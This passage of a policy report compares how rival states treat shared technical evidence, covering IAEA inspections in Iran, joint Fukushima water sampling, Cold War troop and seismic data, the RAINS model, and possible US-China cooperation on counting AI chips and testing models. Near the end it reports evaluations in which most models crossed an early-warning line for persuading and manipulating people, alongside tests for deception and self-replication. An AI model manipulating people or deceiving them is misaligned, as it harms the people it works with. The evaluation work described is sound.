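The figure of 440.9 kilograms is far more precise than anything SIPRI could produce from public documents, but it describes the stock before the bombing. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. They have not seen it for about 17 months, and the figure does not show where it is now.

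Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is responsible for the loss of monitoring. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four governments behind the 2025 resolution accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented a visit. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

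Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions allow. It argues that inspections are impossible while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. The United States and Israel attacked the country again in February 2026. Iran has also complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked that inspectors' knowledge not be "disclosed, misused or exploited".

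Iran has an obvious interest in hiding its uranium, so its stated reasons deserve some scepticism. But the worry about inspectors' data has a precedent, because American intelligence used UNSCOM, another UN inspection body, to spy on Iraq in the 1990s. A state that expects to be bombed also has reason to hide the location of its material from inspectors who must report it to 35 governments, even if those inspectors are honest. Chinese data centre operators have a milder version of this concern, since public information about their machines has led to sanctions.

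### Fukushima: China rejects a safety finding

The agency's dispute with China concerned seawater and fish. Japan planned to filter most radioactive substances out of water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which was wrecked in 2011, and then release the water into the sea. The filters cannot remove tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen, so the operator dilutes the water until the tritium is well below legal limits. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment.

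China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the report's release hasty. It said the text did not fully reflect the views of the experts who took part, that not all of them shared the conclusion, and that Japan could not use it as a "greenlight". One of those experts, Liu Senlin of the China Institute of Atomic Energy, also expressed disappointment, according to Xinhua's *IAEA expert* (2023). Including a Chinese scientist in the review did not make the result acceptable to Beijing, and it gave Beijing a participant who could say that the agency had not listened.

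These are mostly complaints about legitimacy, in Cash and colleagues' sense. China also found support in the report's foreword, where Grossi had written that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of Japan's policy. China Daily (2023) quoted that passage. Western headlines were less precise, and DW's *Japan* (2023) reported that the agency had approved the plan.

Japan began the release on 24 August 2023, and China banned all Japanese seafood the same day. Russia later imposed restrictions of its own.

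### Measuring the same water

In September 2024, Japan agreed to let other countries take part in the monitoring. According to *China and Japan Reach Agreement on Ocean Discharge of Fukushima Nuclear-Contaminated Water* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan would ensure that China and others could carry out "independent sampling" and compare results between laboratories. After taking part, China would start to adjust its ban "based on scientific evidence" and gradually resume imports. The IAEA stressed that the sampling was part of its own programme and under its authority. This let China describe the sampling as independent and Japan present it as an extension of existing IAEA work.

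The IAEA's *"Additional Measures" for Independent Sampling and Analysis* (2025) describes the first round, which took place on 15 October 2024 about three kilometres from the plant. The crew filled a 400-litre container with seawater and drew every laboratory's samples from its valves. Experts from China, South Korea and Switzerland could fill their own bottles. The organisers recorded which valve had filled each bottle and in what order, so that anyone could trace a strange result to its source. Each laboratory, including four in Japan and the IAEA's own in Monaco, received 62 litres and analysed the water on its own premises.

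The agency combined the results into a reference value for each radioactive substance. It then gave each laboratory a zeta score, which is the difference between its result and the reference value divided by the uncertainty of that difference. A score beyond 3 in either direction counts as disagreement. The only such score in the first round belonged to the Third Institute of Oceanography, which is part of China's natural resources ministry. It measured 0.0138 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium-137 per litre, against a reference value of 0.0109:

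(0.0138 − 0.0109) ÷ 0.00079 ≈ 3.7

The Chinese laboratory's caesium result erred in the direction that suited Beijing, but the difference was far too small to affect health, and its strontium result was slightly below the reference value. The caesium result could also be due to chance. The agency scored 20 results in that round, and even if every laboratory had stated its uncertainty correctly, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one falling outside the limits. The agency recommended that the laboratory look for a cause and said the result did not materially reduce confidence in its competence.

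A Russian result in September 2025 was much further from the reference value. Moscow State University reported 3.33 becquerels of tritium per litre of seawater, about 34 times the reference value of 0.099, according to 日本時事新聞's *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. The IAEA left the figure out of the reference value and told the university to check its method before using it again. Even this result was about 1/3,000 of the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water.

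The laboratories agreed closely on fish. Seven of them measured caesium-137 in the same batch of flounder and got between 0.308 and 0.355 becquerels per kilogram, well below Japan's food limit of 100. The Chinese laboratory found 0.341 and the Russian one 0.32.

A rival's laboratory could therefore publish an embarrassing number, and everyone could judge it by a rule set in advance and argue about the method, without the agency having to guess at motives. But all the laboratories received water from the same place on the same day, on visits that Japan knew about beforehand, so a clean sample cannot rule out a bad release on another day. Some laboratories also cannot detect tritium at such low concentrations. In September 2025 the Chinese, South Korean and Swiss laboratories could report only that tritium was below their detection limits, and the agency did not score their tritium results.

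The process is also slow. The agency published the September 2025 results in October 2026, more than 13 months later. Radioactivity in the sea changes slowly, so old results remain useful. But China's official total for AI compute nearly tripled in the twelve months to June 2026, so a count published after such a delay would be out of date.

### The ban ends and returns

The IAEA published the first joint results in May 2025. On 29 June, China's customs authority announced that samples from long-term monitoring had "not shown abnormalities" and that it would resume imports from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures, according to AFP's *China partially lifts ban on Japanese seafood imports* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *China Imposes Additional Retaliation, Halts Japanese Seafood Imports* reports that China had already banned imports from the other ten, including Fukushima and Tokyo, before the release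 began. The partial lifting therefore removed most of the restrictions China added in 2023.

The first shipment, six tonnes of scallops from Hokkaido, left on 5 November. Two days later, Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. On 19 November, China told Japan that it was suspending imports again.

Beijing gave more than one reason. A Japanese official told the Kyodo news agency that China had cited the need to monitor the water. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said there would be no market for Japanese seafood "under the current circumstances", according to CGTN's *No market for Japanese seafood currently* (2025). On 7 November, Mao had promised restrictions if China identified any risk, according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Japan/Aquatic Products* (2025), but there is no sign that a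 laboratory found one in the next 12 days. *China Halts Japanese Seafood Imports Amid Diplomatic Row* (2025), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described the new ban as a response to Takaichi's remarks.

Johnson and Yoshida (2026) report in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* that the ban was still in place a year later, along with Chinese limits on exports of rare earths to Japan. Contaminated water could not explain the limits on rare earths.

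Yet the joint sampling continued, with seven more rounds between the return of the ban and October 2026. Chinese experts took part in at least four. Grossi himself presided over one of these, in June 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Additional Measures under the IAEA Framework* (2026). The China Institute of Atomic Energy, where Liu Senlin worked, has also analysed samples. A notice from METI, Japan's economy ministry, lists it among laboratories whose results the IAEA considers consistent with the 2023 report that Liu had criticised.

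The sampling probably helped to end the first ban. The 2024 agreement made it a condition, and it gave customs officials Chinese evidence to cite when they reversed their position, so they did not have to admit that the IAEA had been right in 2023. Politics also affected the timing. The agreement came days after an attacker fatally stabbed a Japanese schoolboy in Shenzhen, and the Lowy Institute's *Yesterday's stick, today's carrot* suggests that Beijing may partly have wanted to improve deteriorating relations with Japan. Beijing denied that the agreement was connected to the stabbing.

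Sampling did not change China's opinion of the release. In November 2026, Xinhua's *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026) still used Beijing's term "nuclear-contaminated wastewater" and called the release unilateral. Yet Xinhua reported the plant operator's figures for volume and tritium without questioning them. Chinese state media can accept a Japanese company's measurements while rejecting Japan's right to act on them. Measuring the caesium in a flounder does not settle whether Japan should have consulted its neighbours first.

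### The IAEA and SIPRI compared

The two bodies differ in almost every respect that might affect their standing with a rival government:

| | SIPRI | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Public documents only | Treaty right to inspect in most countries, though a government can block it in practice |
| Funding | Swedish core grant for about a quarter of income, then mostly Western project money | Member states, with the United States paying about a quarter of the regular budget |
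| Governance | Board appointed by the Swedish government | Board of 35 states, including the United States, China and Russia |
| Staff | Researchers hired by the institute | Staff from over 100 countries; a state can refuse individual inspectors |
| National intelligence | Does not use it | Accepts it from member states and tries to check it |
| Cost of an adverse finding | Bad publicity | Possible referral to the Security Council and sanctions |

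By most of these measures the IAEA should have more legitimacy than SIPRI. China and Russia help govern the IAEA and their citizens work there, while SIPRI's board currently has no member from either country. But a seat on the IAEA's board also lets a government oppose a finding and vote against it. China has no vote on SIPRI's estimate of its military budget, so it can only complain about the estimate or ignore it.

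Access to nuclear sites improves the IAEA's evidence, but a government can end that access. When Iran shut out the inspectors, the agency lost track of material it had measured to a tenth of a kilogram. By contrast, if China stopped publishing details of its armed police budget, SIPRI would make a rougher estimate from other documents. It would have to stop only if China published no military budget at all.

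Using intelligence is another trade-off. Because SIPRI relies on open sources, it may miss what a government hides, but nobody can accuse it of repeating secrets supplied by an enemy. The IAEA found uranium at Turquzabad because it followed an Israeli tip, and Iran has used the tip to attack the finding.

### Why better evidence can attract stronger attacks

A government deciding whether to attack a finding has to consider how much the finding could harm it as well as the chance of discrediting it. Suppose it has a 30% chance of discrediting a SIPRI estimate, which would prevent 1 unit of harm, and a 5% chance of discrediting an IAEA finding, which would prevent 100. The expected gain is 0.3 units from attacking the SIPRI estimate and 5 from attacking the IAEA finding. The government has almost 17 times as much reason to attack the IAEA finding, even though its chance of success is only one-sixth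 as high.

Strong evidence also leads critics to attack the people and institutions behind it instead of the method. Xiao could dispute SIPRI's figures by questioning its definition of military spending. But Iran can do little about uranium particles except explain them, so it has accused Israel of forgery and the director general of bias. Cheney responded to detailed work on aluminium tubes by recalling the agency's failure before 1991. Such attacks are poor evidence that a measurement is wrong, and may mean only that critics have run out of technical objections.

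The same reasoning applies to praise. Russian institutions have translated SIPRI's Yearbook for their officials, but no Russian budget or weapon has depended on its contents. American compute estimates are similar, because Beijing can ignore Epoch's figure for China with little consequence. If that figure were used to decide whether China had broken a treaty, Beijing would have good reason to challenge how chip counts were converted into compute and who did the conversion, even if inspectors had counted every chip.

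## Shared numbers and models in earlier negotiations

For more than 15 years, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over troop cuts without agreeing how many soldiers the Pact had. In the same period, delegates from rich and poor countries used an American computer model to settle what seabed miners should pay, and a private American group installed seismometers near a Soviet nuclear test site. In the 1990s, European governments used a model built at an institute that both blocs had sponsored to help divide up cuts in sulphur pollution. Participants tend to credit the shared evidence for what followed, but the record only partly supports this.

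### The troop count in Vienna

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, which began in 1973, covered troops in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. The CIA's *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations* (1974) lists reducing the "disproportion" between the two sides' forces among the West's aims. The Soviet delegation denied that any imbalance existed and objected to the word "balanced" in the talks' title, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*.

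Each alliance produced and paid for its own figures. NATO estimated Eastern strength from intelligence, and neither side could inspect the other's barracks. In June 1976 the Eastern delegations gave their own count for the first time, reporting 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO's estimate was roughly 950,000, about 150,000 higher.

NATO had about 790,000 ground troops there. By the Eastern count the alliances were almost equal, but NATO governments said in December 1976 that the East had over 150,000 more ground troops, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned*. The disputed soldiers therefore made up nearly all of the Eastern advantage that NATO wanted to remove.

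NATO proposed a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each side. NATO would have had to withdraw about 90,000 troops to meet it. The Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw about 250,000 by NATO's count, but only 105,000 by its own. Neither side could accept the other's count of Eastern troops without also accepting much of the other's proposal.

Some Western officials suspected that the East had deliberately left troops out. Others thought the two sides were using different counting rules, for instance on whether to include soldiers who did construction and other work that Western armies gave to civilians. NATO might also have assumed that Eastern units were closer to full strength than they were. Both sides presented new data in 1980, but the East never supplied the unit-by-unit figures that could have shown where the two counts differed.

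NATO's count of Eastern troops was also partly a product of negotiation among the allies. In a cable released by the CIA, Washington told its delegation at a NATO conference on these numbers to record a reservation if the conference adopted totals "materially higher" than those agreed that June.

For years the United States insisted that the two sides agree on Eastern troop numbers before signing a treaty. According to a policy paper released by the CIA, the president later authorised American diplomats to explore postponing agreement on the data if the Soviet Union accepted cuts that the West could verify. In December 1985, NATO dropped the demand for an agreed count and asked for inspections instead. The following month, The Christian Science Monitor's commentary *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* described "years of sterile debate" over data, during which negotiators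 had settled many other points.

The two sides went on to argue about the number of inspections, and the talks ended in February 1989 with nothing signed, which suggests that the data had not been the main obstacle. Bluth, who used archives that opened after the Cold War, found that the Eastern side wanted to keep its military advantages while constraining West Germany. Those aims gave it good reason to prolong an argument about counting. Critics in Washington thought troops were the wrong thing to count. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* argued that tanks and aircraft did more to destabilise Europe.

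In January 1989, the Warsaw Pact published figures for its forces and NATO's across the whole of Europe, which filled a page of the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Air & Space Forces Magazine printed them beside NATO's. The two counts of tanks were:

| Who counted | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | 51,500 | 16,424 |
| Warsaw Pact | 59,470 | 30,690 |

The Warsaw Pact reported having 8,000 more tanks than NATO had estimated, and it counted almost twice as many Western tanks as NATO said it had. Different rules for counting stored equipment explain some of these differences. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reports that General John Galvin, NATO's commander, rejected the Eastern claim of rough parity. But the same newspaper's *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* quotes one American official who called the Eastern numbers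 "in the right ballpark".

New talks opened that March, and in November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that allowed each of them 20,000 tanks, without first agreeing how many there were. In the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, a European diplomat said that NATO had once wanted a statistical baseline but now cared more about limits. An error in the starting count changes how many tanks a side must destroy, but not how many it may keep. Each government then had to declare its equipment and admit inspectors, so the disputed estimates mattered much less.

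The treaty also owed a great deal to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had already announced large unilateral withdrawals. Still, the contrast with the earlier talks suggests that the United States and China could cap AI compute without agreeing on whether China now has 1.6 million or 1.9 million H100-equivalents. But they would need to be able to count the chips afterwards, and chips are much easier to hide than tanks.

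### An American model of seabed mining

The UN conference on the Law of the Sea had to decide what companies should pay for mining the deep ocean floor, which belongs to no state. The deposits are potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Developing countries wanted a new International Seabed Authority to receive a large share of the income. Industrial countries warned that high charges would prevent mining altogether. Nobody had run a commercial seabed mine, so neither side could cite actual profits.

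J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a cost model in 1978, with funding from the US Commerce Department. The model simulated a single mining project from exploration to the sale of metals. Users entered costs, metal prices, taxes and payments to the Authority, and the model calculated the company's rate of return, r. This is the interest rate at which the project's income just covers its costs:

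Σ (revenueₜ − costsₜ − paymentsₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ = 0

The sum runs over every year t of the project. An early payment reduces the return more than the same payment made later, because the company has to finance it for longer.

*Getting to Yes* (Roger Fisher and William Ury, 1981) describes the use of an economic model in the Law of the Sea negotiations over deep-seabed mining fees. India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million for each site, while the United States wanted no initial fee. The model showed that India's fee, due about five years before a mine earned any revenue, would make it nearly impossible for a company to mine, and India's delegate agreed to reconsider. It also undercut the American position by showing that companies could afford some initial fee. American negotiators had until then relied mostly on what the mining companies told them.

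A simple calculation shows why the timing mattered so much. Suppose that a company needs a return of 18% a year. By the time production starts, a $60 million fee paid five years earlier has cost it

60 × 1.18⁵ ≈ $137 million,

which is equivalent to about $26 million a year over 20 years of mining. If the Authority valued money at 5% a year, it would be just as happy with $6 million a year as with the initial fee. Any annual payment between $6 million and $26 million would therefore leave both sides better off than the fee would. A model can reveal such a bargain even if the two sides never agree about the future price of nickel.

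Delegates tested the model mainly by running their own proposals through it and changing the assumptions. They could also question the MIT team at seminars that Quaker and Methodist groups organised away from the conference. In August 1979, the conference received an informal analysis of a Norwegian payment plan by one of the model's builders and James Sebenius, a member of the American delegation. Delegates could check whether the results were consistent and how much they depended on metal prices, but they could not check the forecasts against experience because there was no working mine.

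In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) examined four negotiations that used models, including this one, and concluded that a model can mediate when it appears "independent and credible". The parties then have common ground on which to test proposals, and they can be "convinced" to change position without "conceding" to an opponent. The MIT model looked independent because its builders had designed it to help with American regulation, not to defend a position at the conference, and had published how it worked. Its results also embarrassed the American delegation, and by Calvert's reasoning that should have impressed the developing countries. But the model was less independent than it appeared, because Sebenius worked for the government that had paid for it and one of its builders worked with him during the talks.

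The model probably helped shape the text. The 1982 convention set a fee of $500,000 for each application and $1 million a year after that, and tied the remaining payments to production or profits. Later scholars have looked for wider causes. According to Braeuninger and Koenig (2000), Sebenius's own later book on the financial terms stresses the long horizon of the mining regime and the parties' different attitudes to risk and probability. Those differences made a bargain possible, and the model helped delegates find it.

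Although the negotiators had agreed on the sums, President Reagan refused to sign the convention because he objected to its rules for seabed mining, and most other industrial countries held off ratifying it. A 1994 agreement replaced much of the financial scheme before any company had paid under it. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values clash.

#### Is Epoch AI in the same position?

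Like the MIT team, Epoch AI is an American group that publishes its methods and has served people who had no comparable tool of their own. Outsiders can also change Epoch's assumptions, for example by choosing a different detection rate in its study of chip smuggling, much as delegates could change the nickel price in the MIT team's model.

But the MIT model described an imaginary company and contained no Indian secrets. A delegate could learn from it what a fee would do and accept the results without admitting anything about India's strength or conduct. Epoch's best-known estimates cover how much compute China has and how much of it was smuggled. A Chinese official who accepted them would be conceding facts that might lead to new sanctions.

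The interests also differ. Rich and poor countries would both have lost if no company found seabed mining worthwhile, because there would have been no income to share. The United States and China compete over their shares of the world's compute, and a figure that helps one may hurt the other. The seabed case is therefore a good precedent for an American model that answers "what if" questions, such as how many large training runs a proposed cap would allow each country, but it offers little evidence on whether China would accept an American count of its chips.

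In the seabed case, the International Seabed Authority later paid for a model itself, hiring an MIT laboratory to compare payment systems, as described in MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022). The Authority's member states thus became the client for an American model, but people still disputed its inputs. Some people following the negotiations worried that it overvalued certain metals, according to DSM Observer's *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model* (2020).

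### Seismometers near a Soviet test site

In the 1980s American officials gave two reasons for not joining a ban on underground nuclear tests. They said that nobody could verify one, and that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit set by a 1974 treaty. Both claims depended on seismology. Scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from tremors recorded abroad, and American seismologists disagreed about how to interpret them.

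On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the American one in Nevada. American scientists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. By then Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests for almost a year and was urging the United States to do the same.

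The NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The money came from private donors. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), written by scientists from both countries, lists the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation among them. The Soviet side built the stations and staffed them alongside the Americans, and both teams had access to the recordings.

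#### What each government refused

The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons opposed such agreements. Thomas Cochran, the physicist who directed the project for the NRDC, says in *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (Hughes, 2026) that Evgeny Velikhov of the Soviet Academy invited the Americans before he had all the permissions he needed and "never got them". By his account, when the team arrived in Moscow with 20 tons of equipment, officials would not let it travel to the area around the test site. Cochran and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary" to the research. The Americans could then set up stations about 200 kilometres from the test site, but could not enter it.

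The restriction took effect in February 1987, when the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing. Officials ordered the Americans to switch off their instruments for at least three days, although the project was meant to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. Associated Press' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reports that Cochran had asked Gorbachev, without success, to let the instruments keep running.

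The American government also imposed limits. It would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites unless they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, Washington's preferred method, which measures an explosion's shock wave with a cable in a nearby hole. Soviet scientists came to the United States in November 1986 but had to choose the sites from documents. Cochran told Spencer (1995), in *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995*, that the NRDC threatened to sue over the visas. The Nevada stations began full operation only in early 1988.

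#### What the stations recorded

The teams measured background noise, earthquakes and mining explosions. In September 1987 they also set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes in Kazakhstan, which let them measure how the ground carried a signal of known size. Soviet specialists later installed their own recording system beside the American one at Deep Springs, California. Each side could compare its instruments with the other's, as laboratories did decades later using seawater from Fukushima.

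*Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history of the Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests, reports that three stations 200 to 300 kilometres from a test site could reliably detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons. It also reports that the rock in Kazakhstan absorbs less of a seismic wave than the rock in Nevada. An explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, should therefore produce a signal more than twice as large as an equal explosion in Nevada.

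That difference can greatly distort an estimate. As a common approximation, the size of a signal grows with the explosive yield raised to the power 0.75. If the signal is twice as large because of the rock, an analyst who uses the rule for Nevada will overestimate the yield by a factor of

2^(1/0.75) ≈ 2.5.

If a 100-kiloton test were mistaken for one of 250 kilotons, a legal test would appear to break the 150-kiloton limit. In *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, Cochran (1990) told the US Senate that this kind of error lay behind the accusations of Soviet cheating. He cited a 1988 finding by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

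In 1988 the American and Soviet governments obtained better evidence by each measuring one nuclear explosion at the other's test site and exchanging the yields of five earlier tests. These data helped specialists correct their estimates. In 1990, however, the American government still kept the yields secret, although Moscow did not object to publication, so independent seismologists could not use them to check either government's claims.

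#### How much did the data matter?

The participants make large claims for the project. Three of the physicists involved in these exchanges say in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) that Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" on the US House of Representatives. On 8 August 1986, the House voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton for a year. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who worked on the measure, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the result surprised even supporters of a test ban.

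The recordings can have had little influence on the vote, because it took place 30 days after the Americans reached Kazakhstan, three months before the Soviet side finished the permanent stations and over a year before the test explosions. Members of Congress were responding to Moscow's decision to let the Americans in. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn, and Congress did not halt American testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

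Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that the project mainly showed politicians and the public what seismology could do, which left less room for misleading claims. Seismologists who had taken part told them that specialists in both countries already knew most of the results, including the difference between the rocks. Amramina and Pilipenko add that governments choose whichever expert opinion suits them. Soviet censors cut articles about alleged Soviet violations out of Western journals, even articles that defended the Soviet Union.

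Better evidence did not change the minds of officials who opposed a test ban for other reasons. Cochran's Senate comments quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that time "wasted" on monitoring techniques would make it easier to resist a complete test ban. Scientists do not always agree after meeting, either. According to the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, Soviet and American scientists in the test-ban talks of the late 1950s split along national lines over instruments, theories and data.

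The project depended heavily on one leader. Cochran recalls that, through Velikhov, the NRDC had better access to decision-makers in Moscow than in Washington during the Gorbachev years. *The paradox of state strength*, a study of Soviet and Russian security policy, finds that foreign campaigners for disarmament became freer but less effective as the centralised Soviet system broke down after 1989. Von Hippel and colleagues acknowledge that the current governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists.

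The monitoring continued after the campaign ended. In 1988 the US government began paying for the Soviet stations through a consortium of universities. According to Cochran, the new operators placed their instruments right beside the NRDC's so that officials could deny taking over a private project they had opposed. A 1989 article in Physics Today explains that officials sometimes welcome private scientists despite their misgivings, because the scientists can explore technical ground as "scouts" without committing the government to anything.

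### Acid rain and the RAINS model

In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the sulphur that crossed their borders, by at least 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without an integrated model. A uniform cut is simple to negotiate, but pollution from some countries falls on sensitive forests and lakes, while much of the pollution from others does little damage. For the next agreement, governments wanted to concentrate cuts where they would do the most good.

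They turned to the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model (RAINS), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states, had founded the institute in 1972, and their successors paid most of its core budget. The US government stopped its official support in the early 1980s, and an American scientific academy then kept up the country's membership with private help. IIASA began work on RAINS at about the same time.

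RAINS started with the fuel that each country expected to burn and calculated its sulphur emissions. It then used results from the European monitoring programme EMEP to estimate where the sulphur would fall, and compared the amounts with each area's critical load, the most sulphur that the soil or water can take without long-term harm. In its "optimization mode", RAINS searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that met a given target:

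minimise Σ Cᵢ(Eᵢ), subject to Σ aᵢⱼEᵢ + bⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every area j

Here Eᵢ is country i's emissions and Cᵢ is the cost of keeping them that low. aᵢⱼ is the share of those emissions that falls on area j, bⱼ is the sulphur that falls there from other sources, and Dⱼ is the most sulphur the target allows there.

Suppose 30% of country A's sulphur falls on a damaged forest and 10% of country B's does. To spare the forest 3,000 tonnes a year, A would have to cut its emissions by 10,000 tonnes or B by 30,000. If each tonne costs $500 to remove in A and $200 in B, the total is $5 million in A and $6 million in B. A should make the cut, even though each tonne costs more there.

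#### Whose data went into it

According to Li, in *RAINS. User's Guide*, the model's standard scenario used official government projections of energy use. The International Energy Agency compiled them for Western Europe, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe did so for Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The institute therefore did not have to persuade governments to accept a foreigner's estimate. National scientists also mapped the critical loads for their own countries.

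A government could exaggerate its cleaning costs so that the model would assign it a smaller cut. Outside comparison made this harder. UNECE (1998) describes projects in which national experts compared their own energy data and cost estimates with those in RAINS. Governments also formally reviewed the model's data on nitrogen oxides and ammonia in late 1996. Both came after the 1994 sulphur protocol and prepared for a wider agreement in 1999. For the 1994 protocol, the clearest safeguard is that governments had supplied many of the model's inputs themselves.

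Official inputs can be unreliable. After 1989, the energy plans of the former communist countries no longer matched their economies, so modellers had to replace projections that governments had recently approved.

#### From the model to the protocol

The negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between the sulphur falling on sensitive areas and the amount those areas could tolerate. RAINS calculated the cheapest combination of national cuts that would achieve this, and the 1994 protocol set a different ceiling for each country instead of requiring the same percentage cut from all. IIASA says in *The RAINS Model* that RAINS was the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, and that governments could not have negotiated the later agreement on several pollutants without a model like it.

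An institute has an interest in making such claims about its own model. The model clearly influenced the form of the protocol, because national ceilings based on damage would have been very hard to calculate by hand. It had less influence on the commitments governments accepted. Britain agreed to cut its emissions by 80% from 1980 levels, close to what the 60% target implied, but was given until 2010 to do it and had to cut only 50% by 2000. Much of the fall in Europe's sulphur pollution would have happened anyway, as factories closed in the East and British power stations changed from coal to gas.

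The governments that used RAINS to divide up the cuts also no longer belonged to hostile alliances. Scientists from both blocs had worked together at IIASA in the 1980s, but the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved by 1991, three years before the protocol. The governments therefore did not have to worry that a sulphur estimate would help an enemy choose targets.

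## Could rivals measure AI together?

American and Chinese government bodies have not yet published a joint count of AI chips or a joint test of AI models, although Chinese and Japanese laboratories analyse the same seawater near Fukushima. The United States and China both have institutions that could take part in such work, and in autumn 2026 their governments set up a dialogue on AI. So far it has dealt mainly with incidents and weapons, and only briefly with measurement.

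### A testing network without China

The governments that already test AI models together are mostly American allies and partners. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

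In their first exercise, institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 to see how small differences in method changed the scores. In the second, they ran safety tests on two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and found that the models' safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English. A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, and again the institutes were more interested in how to run the tests than in ranking the models.

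This work is useful to rivals because it shows how much of the difference between two scores comes from the testers. A laboratory in Beijing could download the models from the first two exercises and try to reproduce the results. But it had no say in which harms the institutes tested for or what counted as a safe answer in Mandarin. Britain and the United States also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without a Chinese partner.

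### Possible Chinese partners

China's counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which held its launch event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The association's leaders say the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, although the exact relationship is unclear.

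As of mid-2025, CnAISDA did not test models itself, but some of its members did, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the ministry institute that also produces one of China's official compute totals. Some of their tests check for outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image. Others check for dangers that Western institutes also study, such as whether a model could help someone make chemical weapons. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge.

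Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), could help count chips through its contacts among chipmakers. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor industry association. But it also provides testing services to the military industry, which could make American officials reluctant to exchange data with it.

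Chinese laboratories have also begun to publish risk reports. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and Western models for seven dangers, including hacking, deception and self-replication. For each danger it set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. An American institute could use the same two levels even if it disagreed about where to set them.

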